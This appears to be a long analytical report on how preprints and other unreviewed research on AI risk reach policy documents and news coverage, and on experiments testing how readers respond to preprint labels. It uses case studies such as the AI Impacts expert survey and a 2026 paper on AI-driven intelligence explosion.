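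For *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025), Suh, Bang and Han of Stony Brook University in New York searched Web of Science, an index of scholarly publications, for papers with the keywords "AI" and "policy". They then calculated the share that cited at least one arXiv preprint.

| Year | United States | Europe | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | 31.4% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
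| 2020 | 28.5% | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| 2021 | 43.6% | 31.3% | 41.3% |
| 2023 | 50.4% | 40.9% | 44.9% |
| 2024 | 37.8% | 38.4% | 42.2% |

The long-term rise is clear, but the explanation is doubtful. Suh and colleagues link the American increases to the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT. But the largest American increase in their figures was from 2017, when the share was 8.1%, to 2018, before either event. The American share fell in 2020 and again in 2024. Some percentages in their text also don't match their tables. For Europe in 2024, the text gives 48.1%, but the table lists 633 of 1,647 papers, which is 38.4%.

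The search may also have picked up papers unrelated to government. In machine learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and technical papers on that subject cite arXiv heavily. Suh and colleagues did not assess the papers' subjects, so it is hard to say how much this inflated the figures.

A second Stony Brook study, by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne, counted scholarly papers, as the first study did, not documents that governments had issued. Suh, Bang and Han also state that they did not examine official policy documents. Tran and colleagues, however, report that Suh and Byrne found that citation of preprints in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024, and note that this is close to their own figure of 41.9%.

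The match with 41.9% is probably a coincidence. The first Stony Brook study measured the share of papers that cited at least one preprint, whereas Tran and colleagues measured the share of references that were preprints. If ten papers have 50 references each, and four of the papers cite one preprint each while the rest cite none, the first measure is 40% and the second is 0.8% (4 of 500).

The Stony Brook figures matter to officials indirectly. The papers in the index are mostly peer-reviewed, but by 2024 roughly two in five of them relied on at least one preprint. A civil servant who reads only journals will therefore still come across unreviewed findings, often without noticing.

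### What official documents cite

Most research on citations in policy documents uses Overton, a database that collects texts from governments, think tanks and international bodies. Adie, Hart and Shamash (2026), in *Characterising the policy landscape*, put its size at more than 21 million documents. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined 17.5 million of them and found scholarly references in 7.7%. The share was 31.0% for think tanks, 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and only 4.7% for governments. A government text may rest on research that it doesn't cite, so the 4.7% is a better measure of how often governments cite research than of how often they use it.

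Policy documents are usually slow to cite new work. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, matched 18 million papers with the policy documents that Overton had collected by June 2020. Policy documents had cited 6.47% of the papers from 2010 at least once, but only 0.78% of those from 2019, which had had less time to collect citations. The share cited over the whole decade was 0.93% in mathematics and computer science, compared with 12.34% in the social sciences and humanities. Review articles had the highest share of any type, at over 8%, but arXiv's computer science section no longer accepts them before peer review.

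Some preprints avoid this delay. During the pandemic, the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cited preprints that were only days old, according to Overton's blog. The InterAcademy Partnership reports that policy documents cite open access articles almost a year earlier than paywalled ones. Preprints are free to read, so part of their advantage may come from open access, which journals could also offer, rather than from skipping review. But authors who make their work free may also promote it more, which could explain part of the gap.

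Reputation also seems to speed a paper's path into policy. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) traces 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations cited between 2015 and 2023. A small, closely connected group of scientists dominated, and policy documents cited their papers soon after publication. Influence was more dispersed in AI governance than in established fields such as climate modelling. The quick citations fit Kuhle's model, in which a reader without time to check a paper judges it by its author's name, although the most influential scientists may also do the most useful work.

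Overton is poorly suited to counting preprints on AI. It identifies scholarly references by looking them up in Crossref, a registry of DOIs, which are permanent document identifiers. Biology and medical preprints usually have Crossref DOIs, but arXiv registers its DOIs with a different agency, so Overton probably misses many AI preprints. It also finds fewer references in documents from Asia, Africa and Latin America, partly because its method works best on Western citation styles. Overton classes think-tank reports as policy documents, so if a ministry cited RAND's biology study, it would normally record one policy document citing another and no use of research.

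These gaps may explain part of the difference between two studies. Tran and colleagues found that 41.9% of research citations were to preprints. Furnas and Wang (2026) used Overton to study Congress and US think tanks in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, where the share is only a few percent. Their congressional documents cover every subject and stop before ChatGPT existed. The papers they studied typically took about ten years to receive a policy citation. An AI risk assessment that old would describe systems nobody still uses, so AI policy either draws on newer, less settled work or does without research on current models.

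### Research that arrives second-hand

Officials often learn of a finding through another policy document. *How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 10,000 policy documents on AI and over 1.6 million links from them to research articles. About 94% of the links were indirect, meaning that the document cited another policy document that had cited the article. International organisations were the most important intermediaries.

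The 94% partly reflects how indirect links multiply. A national strategy that cites one international report with a thousand references gains a thousand indirect links, even if its drafters read only three pages of the report. Still, the route Cao and colleagues describe matters for unreviewed work. An author posts a preprint, the International AI Safety Report cites it, and a ministry cites the report. The ministry's readers see a reference to an official, government-backed publication, and they would have to open it and find the right note to learn that the evidence was a preprint. If the preprint's authors later revise the result, the correction has to pass through both documents to reach those readers.

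The panel's expert writers may well have judged the preprint more carefully than a journal's referees would have, in which case the indirect route adds a check. But if a panel misreads a preprint, the error can spread to dozens of countries.

### Which party cites what

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, published in *Science*, linked congressional committee documents and the publications of 121 ideological think tanks to the papers they cited. Only about 5% of those papers were cited by both partisan sides. Their 2024 working paper had reported the same figure fifteen months earlier.

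In the working paper, documents from Democratic-controlled committees were almost 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones, and more of the papers they cited had passed peer review. The gap remained when the team compared documents on nearly identical subjects, so differences in what each party cares about can't fully explain it. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 188 more times in the next two-year term. However, committee documents include hearings, and the team assigned each document to the majority party, so a paper that a Republican's witness submitted to a Democratic-controlled committee would count as Democratic.

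In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025), Wang said the results raise the question of whether politicians use science selectively to support their existing beliefs. If they do, releasing a report early may mainly help whichever side already agrees with it. Furnas and Wang offer some support for this. Among papers with at least two policy citations, those that both sides had cited were older and less likely to be preprints. Papers cited by both sides made up 6.7% of this group, compared with the 14.1% expected if party made no difference. In computer science, the share cited by both sides was about a fifth to a quarter of what would be expected by chance.

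Both parties may accept older papers because other researchers have had time to confirm them. But these are correlations, and both sides may instead be citing famous papers, which tend to be old. Two legislators can also cite the same paper for opposite purposes, much as the senators and ITIF did with different versions of RAND's study.

### Evidence that witnesses bring to hearings

Counting references misses much of what legislators hear. Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) uses thematic analysis to identify recurring ideas in what people said at the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, and does not count citations. Tran and colleagues cite it to support their statement that industry has an enormous advantage over universities and civil society in congressional testimony. That would make hearings quite different from dockets, where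 anyone can submit a comment and businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations.

Dario Amodei warned about biological weapons at one of these hearings in July 2023. He based the warning on a study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity specialists and that no journal had reviewed. Unlike readers of a preprint, senators could question him about the study, but few had the training to challenge the biology. A count of preprints in congressional documents would not include this exchange.

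### What a citation can show

An official may cite a paper to make a document look thorough, to support a decision already made, or because the paper changed the decision, and the citation looks the same in each case. Social Science Space (2018) criticises British research funders for assuming that policymakers are keen to use expertise and that using it leads to better policy. Funders who believe this will tend to treat every citation as evidence of influence.

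*From Evidence to Impact* used software to compare the reference lists of clinical guidelines on diabetes with their text. It found that two problems were pervasive. Guidelines listed papers that they gave no credit in the text ("token citations"), and they credited research in the text that they never formally cited ("hidden citations"). Diabetes guidelines exist to summarise medical evidence, so one would expect them to be referenced unusually carefully. A ministry's AI strategy, which has to satisfy several departments and a minister, is unlikely to be referenced more carefully.

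Citation counts also don't show whether policymakers found a paper before or after they chose a policy. If a senator's staff had settled on a licensing bill before they looked for sources, a footnote to a preprint shows only that they found the preprint useful. To learn which came first, someone would have to compare successive drafts of the bill, as is possible with California's SB 53.

Hidden influence is harder to study because researchers have nothing to count. For example, RAND sent its written suggestions for Biden's executive order directly to the people drafting it, so those suggestions would not appear in any of these citation counts.

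## How news media report unreviewed AI risk research

Officials also learn about research from the news, which dockets and policy databases don't record. Most people will see only a reporter's account of a study. What they learn depends on which unreviewed studies reporters cover and whether the reporters mention that no journal has reviewed the work.

### Preprints in the news since 2014

*Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Post-pandemic* (Alperin, Shores and colleagues, 2024) examines how often 92 English-language outlets that regularly cover research mentioned preprints. It uses data from Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of scholarly work. Between 2014 and 2023, the outlets mentioned preprints about 61,000 times and journal articles 2.3 million times, so preprints made up about 2.6% of the total.

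Preprints' share of research mentions rose sharply during the pandemic and then fell. In January 2021 it was 4.5%, compared with the 2.4% expected from the earlier trend. By the end of 2023 it was down to 2.1%, compared with an expected 3.5%, and the number of preprint mentions was 68% below trend.

Alperin and colleagues think flawed preprints made journalists more cautious. One from January 2020 claimed to find similarities between the new coronavirus and HIV, and suggested that people might have engineered the virus. Its authors withdrew it two days later, but by then it had spread through news sites, podcasts and social media. Caution is a plausible explanation, but counting mentions can't show reporters' reasons. Mentions of journal articles also fell to 35% below trend, so outlets may have been covering less research overall. Even after allowing for that, preprints got only about half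 the expected coverage.

Coverage of arXiv, where most computing preprints appear, was almost exactly on trend in December 2023, though the estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be almost 50% higher or lower. ArXiv also carries physics, mathematics and astronomy, and Alperin and colleagues did not separate the subjects, so a rise in AI stories could have hidden a fall in stories about other fields. Journalists had apparently not turned away from arXiv as they had from medical preprints, but the figures don't show how they treated AI papers. The count also covers only nine preprint servers, so it leaves out reports that think tanks publish on their own websites.

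Alice Fleerackers, who also worked on the count, led a separate study of whether early Covid-19 stories disclosed a preprint's status. About half described the work as preliminary, unreviewed, in need of verification or otherwise uncertain. Outlets called it simply "research" much more often than they called it a preprint. Nobody seems to have repeated the study for stories about AI, and the Covid-19 figure may be a poor guide to them, because health reporters had a strong reason to be careful in 2020 and the word "preprint" was in the news.

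### Which AI harms the news covers

News articles about AI mention existential risks less often than several other kinds of harm. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to list the negative effects mentioned in English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. The model listed 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles in 27 countries. Harms to society were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related harms, unsafe content, effects on people's thinking, existential risks and environmental damage. The mix varied with the political leaning of the outlet.

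Existential risk came fifth of six, but the method gives equal weight to a harm in the headline and one in the last paragraph. A story that led with extinction and mentioned job losses and bias further down would count once for extinction and twice for other harms. Paywalls and dead links also kept the team from collecting about three-quarters of the articles it sought, probably including many from the newspapers that officials read. The sample ends in October 2024, long before the incidents and warnings of 2026. *Global Perspectives* was itself still under review when its authors posted it.

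O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that a few powerful voices dominate public debate, which tends to highlight extreme promises and threats. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether those voices were typical. In an earlier version of the results, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 54% of respondents said AI had more benefits than risks, 33% said the two were about equal and 9% said the risks were greater.

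Both findings can be right, because existential risk can be a small share of AI coverage and still supply many of the most prominent stories. In its own story, Tech Brew reported carefully on a preprint. It used the word "preprint", attributed to the researchers the claim that their survey was the largest of its kind, and warned that they had collected the answers the previous summer, before AI models that reason step by step came out.

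### The AI Impacts survey

In January 2024, the research group AI Impacts posted a preprint by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The previous autumn, they had sent a survey to people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15%, or 2,778 people, replied. Each person received only some of the questions, so AI Impacts could test different wordings on different people.

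| Respondents estimated the probability that ... | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% |
| The same happens within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |

The last outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more probable. Yet respondents as a group gave the narrower outcome twice the probability, though no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version. Perhaps a question that describes how things go wrong makes the disaster easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

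Wording mattered even more for dates. When AI Impacts asked researchers about machines outperforming people at every task, they gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2047. When it asked about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to defend. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the framing of a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

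New Scientist's headline was "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". The number is accurate as a median, but half of the scientists answered 5% or less, half answered 5% or more, and some were very far from it. The headline also left out the loss of human power, which the question had included alongside extinction. An editor could have used the same preprint to report that 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Neither headline would have shown that 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

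Later that month, Scientific American ran a critical article headlined "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", which questioned whether the survey leaned towards an alarmist view. Self-selection is a reasonable worry. Suppose 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. With a 15% response rate, they would make up about 6% of the people AI Impacts invited. If none of the people who didn't respond agreed with them, the true share would be 6%, and if all of them agreed, it would be 91%. The real figure is presumably far from both extremes, but the word "thousands" in a headline doesn't narrow that range.

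The paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, 21 months after the first headlines. Its main figures were unchanged, so anyone who had relied on the preprint for them had not been misled by an early version. But the delay could make the survey answers look more recent than they were. In its forecasting report in early 2026, RAND described this as the most recent large-scale expert survey and cited it with its 2025 date, although the answers were from 2023 and more than two years old. Tech Brew had thought a gap of less than a year was worth a warning.

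RAND also wrote that the estimate for full automation of labour covered economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts had asked when occupations would become automatable and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Readers who trusted RAND's description would have had a simple but wrong explanation for the 69-year gap. Language models drafted most of RAND's report and people checked it, though a human author could easily have made the same mistake.

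In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers questioned in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, only about a third preferred slower progress. Opinion has probably shifted, given what happened between the surveys, but the size of the shift is uncertain because they asked different questions of different people. As with the AI Impacts survey, the results depend heavily on who was invited and how many replied.

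Sandle wrote that unease was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners", but this was already clear from the 2023 results, in which at least 38% of respondents saw a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The new finding is the support for slowing AI development. Researchers can want a slowdown even if they think catastrophe is unlikely, so this support alone does not establish the "alarm" in Sandle's headline.

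### The intelligence explosion paper

On 28 September 2026, 22 authors published a warning that AI systems may soon improve themselves very quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1964, and experts still disagree about whether it has begun. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, some observers think the use of AI in AI research looks like the start of the loop, while others compare that use to the switch from paper to digital spreadsheets.

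Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI policy think tank GovAI, is the lead author of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). His co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the paper directly, and GovAI's page for it lists no journal or conference. Because the paper is mostly an argument based on other people's data, arXiv's computer science section might well have refused it under an October 2025 rule that requires review articles and position papers to pass peer review before submission.

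The argument begins with Anthropic's estimate that in August 2026 its models did 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic explained in September that the estimate relied on ratings by its own models. A referee would probably have asked how reliable those ratings were.

Chan and colleagues then point out that software can be copied. A leading laboratory employs thousands of researchers, but once AI reaches expert level, the laboratory's computers could run the equivalent of millions. If those AI researchers build better ones, progress might speed up again. Whether it does depends on the returns to research effort, which they call *r*. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of cumulative research effort produces *r* doublings of capability, and the AI workforce grows in proportion to capability while the number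 of chips stays the same. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Time taken by each successive doubling | Doublings until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | Never |
| 1.0 | The same | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 20 |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 7 |

The paper estimates *r* from historical data on three areas of AI research, and its central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. All of them are above the critical value of 1, but 1.2 is not far above it, and nobody knows whether past returns will hold once machines do the research. If they do and AI takes over all of the research, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

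Chan and colleagues say this is far from certain, since a shortage of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs could each prevent it. But they want governments to prepare now, because there may be little time to act once it starts. They recommend placing auditors inside AI companies, requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, and developing ways to slow or stop that research.

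### What the outlets took from it

In the Axios article *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) called the report a "white paper", described Hinton's participation as "noteworthy" and gave the doubts their own paragraph. He quoted no outside expert. In The Next Web article *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) put the authors' names and jobs at the top. She noted that they wrote in a personal capacity and that some of the forecasts were tentative extrapolations.

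In *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 董 presented the paper as the first on the subject by the "AI godfather" Hinton and led with the five-week figure. The headline left out the condition that AI must first take over all the research, but the body of the article included it. The article also called the paper the most systematic and weighty formal study of the question so far, a description that makes the paper sound more like reviewed science than Olson's term "white paper" does.

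The Korean site iNews24 led with the threat to humanity. According to Stan, the paper says some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, reported this as the researchers' own judgement that AI could automate most such projects within two years.

At a briefing for reporters in Washington the day after publication, Chan and his GovAI colleague Sam Manning shifted most of the discussion to what was already going wrong, such as companies running powerful models internally without their usual safeguards. Gioino (2026) focused on these problems in the Fortune article *'We can't trust them completely'*. This coverage was probably more useful to an official than a forecast, since a regulator can ask a company which safeguards it has switched on.

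| Story | What it led with | Description of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Olson, Axios | The chance to act may pass | A white paper by leading researchers and policy figures |
| Stan, The Next Web | The names of the authors | A paper from a Cambridge programme |
| 董, Wallstreetcn | A year's progress in five weeks | Hinton's first paper on self-improving AI |
| 정, iNews24 | A threat to humanity | A joint paper by 22 researchers |
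| Gioino, Fortune | Safeguards switched off today | A paper about a future risk |

All five stories describe the same paper, but so differently that a reader of one might not recognise it from another. The journalists didn't have to invent anything, because the paper is long and editors could choose from its forecast, its list of dangers and its list of remedies. They would have had the same choice if the paper had been peer reviewed.

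### The official response

No government seems to have answered the paper by name. The closest thing to a reply came on 3 October, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised "alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community". He was talking about AI leaders in general (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown in September, and Bessent replied that they should slow down themselves. His criticism would not fit Chan and colleagues well, because much of their summary proposes solutions.

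Axios reported at the same time that the United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. Five days earlier, Chan and colleagues had recommended sharing information about incidents internationally, but their paper may not have influenced the plan. Bessent had already discussed rogue AI agents with China's vice premier in September, and on the 23rd Bengio had asked the Security Council for shared incident reporting. The plan also left out most of what the paper recommended. President Trump had just said he did not want an AI safety deal with China, and Bessent's main concern was keeping America's lead.

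Seven weeks later, on 19 November, Croxton (2026) wrote in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. The article appeared in Nextgov, a news site for US government technology staff. This shows that the idea of a runaway loop was reaching officials, but by then they could have encountered it in many other places.

### Do famous authors replace peer review?

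Critics of such coverage say that journalists treat well-known names as a substitute for peer review. Stories about the intelligence explosion paper offer some support for this criticism. Fortune's photo caption called it "Geoffrey Hinton's paper", although the same caption named Chan as lead author and GovAI lists Hinton fifth. Hinton also promoted the paper on social media, which may have encouraged journalists to emphasize his name. Kuhle's model would predict that an editor on a deadline would rely on a well-known name in this way.

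Authors' names are some evidence of a paper's reliability. Pachocki and Clark can see how much research AI does at their own companies, which no referee could, and they would be embarrassed to sign something their colleagues knew was false. Employees of rival companies also had to agree on the text. But co-authors, unlike referees, have a stake in the paper's success. Pachocki and Clark also work for the companies whose figures it relies on, and Hinton is known for his work on neural networks, while the five-week figure is closer to economics.

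The AI Impacts survey suggests that researchers don't need to be famous to get news coverage. Few newspaper readers had heard of Katja Grace, and New Scientist's headline credited only "scientists". The claim carried authority because of the number of respondents. A single researcher's opinion can also be enough if the employer is well known. The description of The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* began with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. Hundreds of researchers had given a figure at least that high in the 2023 survey.

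Journalists reply that they do consult outside experts. In interviews from 2022 that Alperin and colleagues cite, health and science reporters said they compared a preprint with other studies, asked unaffiliated scientists to criticize it, and covered it only when the likely benefit to the public outweighed the risk. Some AI coverage meets that standard. TIME, for example, got an outside analyst's view of the Gladstone report even though it had the story first.

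However, the reporters in those interviews were specialists describing their own good habits. Axios filed its story on the intelligence explosion under business. iNews24 took its expert comment from Dawn Song, one of the paper's authors, who had told The Wall Street Journal that people now need AI to monitor AI agents. Fortune relied on two more of the authors, although it did check their complaint about safeguards against what OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted. Fortune could verify that complaint because it was about the present. For a claim about 2028, a reporter can only ask someone who disagrees. CSET's report had set out both sides eight months earlier and would have helped reporters find people who disagreed.

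Only an experiment could settle how much authors' names affect coverage. Editors could receive the same paper with famous or unknown authors, and with or without a note that a journal had accepted it. If the names made much more difference than the note, the critics would be right. The coverage so far can't show how much the names mattered, because the best-known authors also made the most alarming claim, in a month when OpenAI had paused the training of its strongest models.

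### Why coverage is a poor measure of influence

Allaham and colleagues write that the news helps set the agenda for what the public thinks about AI. That is a standard finding in communication research, but they counted articles and did not ask people what they believed. Their count would be the same whether a reader finished the New Scientist story more worried about AI or relieved that the figure was only 5%.

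Simple counts of news stories also depend on how publishers share articles. Croxton's article appeared on both Nextgov and its sister site Defense One, so a search could record one reporter's work as two stories. A wire report that 200 local papers reprint can look like 200 editorial decisions. Story counts can even mislead about the effect on policy. Bessent had clearly noticed the warnings about AI, but he used them to argue that companies should deal with the danger themselves.

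## How readers and officials respond to unreviewed claims

Researchers can test how readers respond to a story by giving similar people different versions of it and comparing their answers. Most experiments on unreviewed research have used findings about psychology or Covid-19 and recruited students or members of the public, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to officials reading about AI.

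### Telling readers that a study is a preprint

*Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) reports five experiments in Germany and the United States. In four of them, participants rated the credibility of the same five research results on a scale from 1 to 7. One result, for example, was that poverty drains people's attention. Some participants read that the results came from peer-reviewed articles, and others read that they came from preprints. All five results had actually appeared in *Nature* or *Science*.

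| What people in the preprint group learned | Participants | Rating if peer reviewed | Rating if preprint | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the word "preprint" | 204 Germans | 4.24 | 4.09 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Only the word "preprint" | 466 Americans | 4.73 | 4.58 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| A paragraph explaining peer review | 113 German students | 4.15 | 3.67 | 0.70 |
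| That preprints are not peer reviewed | 727 Americans, in four groups | 4.65 | 4.42 | 0.21 |
| A three-sentence explanation from the preprint's authors | Same experiment | 4.65 | 4.39 | 0.25 |
| The same explanation with no source given | Same experiment | 4.65 | 4.31 | 0.33 |

The standard deviation measures how much ratings vary from person to person, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and 0.5 medium. At 0.33, a randomly chosen reader who thought the work was peer reviewed would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

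The word "preprint" did very little on its own, presumably because most people don't know what it means. The longest explanation had the largest effect in the table, but it also described peer review as the "gold standard" of scientific journals, which comes close to telling people what to answer. In the remaining experiment, 52 Germans read that explanation and then rated preprints and reviewed articles in general, side by side, a comparison few readers of a news story or a briefing get to make. They gave preprints 4.00 and reviewed articles 5.63.

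Wingen and colleagues were surprised to find that simply stating that preprints are not peer reviewed lowered ratings almost as much as explaining what peer review is, though the result only just reached significance. But Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) later summarised the experiments, in the peer-reviewed article *Public understanding of preprints*, as showing that such a brief statement made no difference.

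The effect on ordinary readers is probably smaller than in the table. In the last experiment, the team excluded about 30% of recruits because they failed the comprehension check twice. Ordinary readers include people skimming a story on a phone, who might well have failed that check. But the explanation lowered ratings more among people who said they knew how scientific publishing works, so an official with a research background might react more strongly than the average participant.

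Readers may be right to trust clinical preprints only slightly less than reviewed articles, since preprints that reach a journal usually keep their main interpretation. The same small reduction in trust could be far too little for an AI forecast that no outsider has checked.

### The same label inside a news story

In April 2021, Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues had 415 American adults read a version of a real *Scientific American* story (*Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain*, 2023). The story described a preprint on whether side effects from a Covid-19 vaccine were a sign that the vaccine worked. Half the versions disclosed that the study was a preprint and briefly explained the term, while the rest called it "a study". The researchers separately varied how the claims were worded. The cautious versions used words like "may" and admitted that the scientists did not know why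 people reacted differently, while the confident ones used words like "shows" and "will".

The preprint label had no detectable effect on trust in the scientists or the story, on attitudes to the vaccine, or even on how uncertain the science seemed. Cautious wording made the science seem more uncertain and lowered trust and willingness to get vaccinated, though only slightly. Trust in the scientists fell among the 40% or so of participants who least wanted to hear about uncertainty, and this accounted for the overall drop.

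In *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025) tried again with a fuller disclosure, which said that outside experts had not yet evaluated the study and no journal had published it. The 431 adults and 837 students both noticed the disclosure, but only the students took it as a sign that the science was less certain. Students who saw it rated the uncertainty at 4.06 out of 7, compared with 3.67 among those who did not. Neither group trusted the scientists or the story any less. Adults who noticed the disclosure most clearly tended to think the science was more certain, perhaps because the story's openness reassured them.

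Cautious wording did not reduce trust this time. Wicke and colleagues had used a milder version, without the open admissions of ignorance, and by late 2021 many people had made up their minds about vaccines. So hedging does not always reduce trust in authors. In earlier studies of cancer and other health topics, readers often trusted hedged stories more.

The experiment in *Using Preprint Sources in Science News* (Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues, 2025) also found no overall effect from disclosing preprint status. People who noticed the disclosure found the news report and the scientists more credible, but Republicans who came away thinking the science was uncertain found both less credible.

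These weak results make sense given how few people know what "preprint" means. Fleerackers and colleagues collected 1,702 definitions of the term. About 28% of students and 10% of the general public mentioned that the work was not peer reviewed, was not yet in a journal or had been released publicly. One participant thought it meant "Easier for the reader to understand." Defining the term in the news story improved the students' answers but not the public's.

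In the University of Georgia's *What is a preprint?*, Fleerackers says that labelling research as a preprint "doesn't seem to move the needle", even when the label comes with a brief definition. She and Ratcliff recommend that reporters explain peer review and warn readers that the findings may change. If readers of AI stories respond the same way, the word "preprint" in the body of an article will do little to offset a headline about extinction.

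Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020) surveyed 3,759 researchers for *Credibility of preprints*. Respondents rated open data and materials and independent checks of a paper's claims as highly important, and information about the author as less important. Kuhle's model predicts the opposite for a reader in a hurry. But the respondents were describing their habits rather than judging papers against a deadline, and people may not know, or may not like to admit, how much a famous name sways them.

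### Disagreement and corrections

A review by Gustafson and Rice, cited by Ratcliff and colleagues, found that people react badly when a message attributes uncertainty to disagreement among experts, but neutrally or favourably when it attributes the uncertainty to gaps in knowledge. In some of the health studies, hedging increased trust only when the caveats came from the scientists who had done the work.

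This is awkward for reports on AI, where experts do disagree. The International AI Safety Report was right to describe the split over loss of control, but if these findings apply to AI, that may have reduced general readers' trust in the report. A reporter who calls an unaffiliated specialist for a second opinion may have the same effect. Officials might react differently, since they regularly deal with conflicting advice.

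The label experiments can't show whether corrections work, because each participant read only one version of one story. RAND's biology study would be a good way to test this. One group would read the interim findings, a second would read the interim findings and then the final results, and a third would read only the final results. If the second group remained more worried than the third, the interim findings would have anchored them.

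### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics often complain that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this complaint, titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords similarly said that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

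*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the topic would differ between groups but the tone would not.

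Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, with *p*-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
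| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, and on most measures they did not make people less worried about present harms. The exception was in the May experiment, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The larger June experiment did not replicate this drop. Its *p*-value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, and a simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of roughly 0.15 points.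 Hoes and Gilardi's title is therefore slightly too definite, but their data are strong evidence against a large distraction effect among individual readers.

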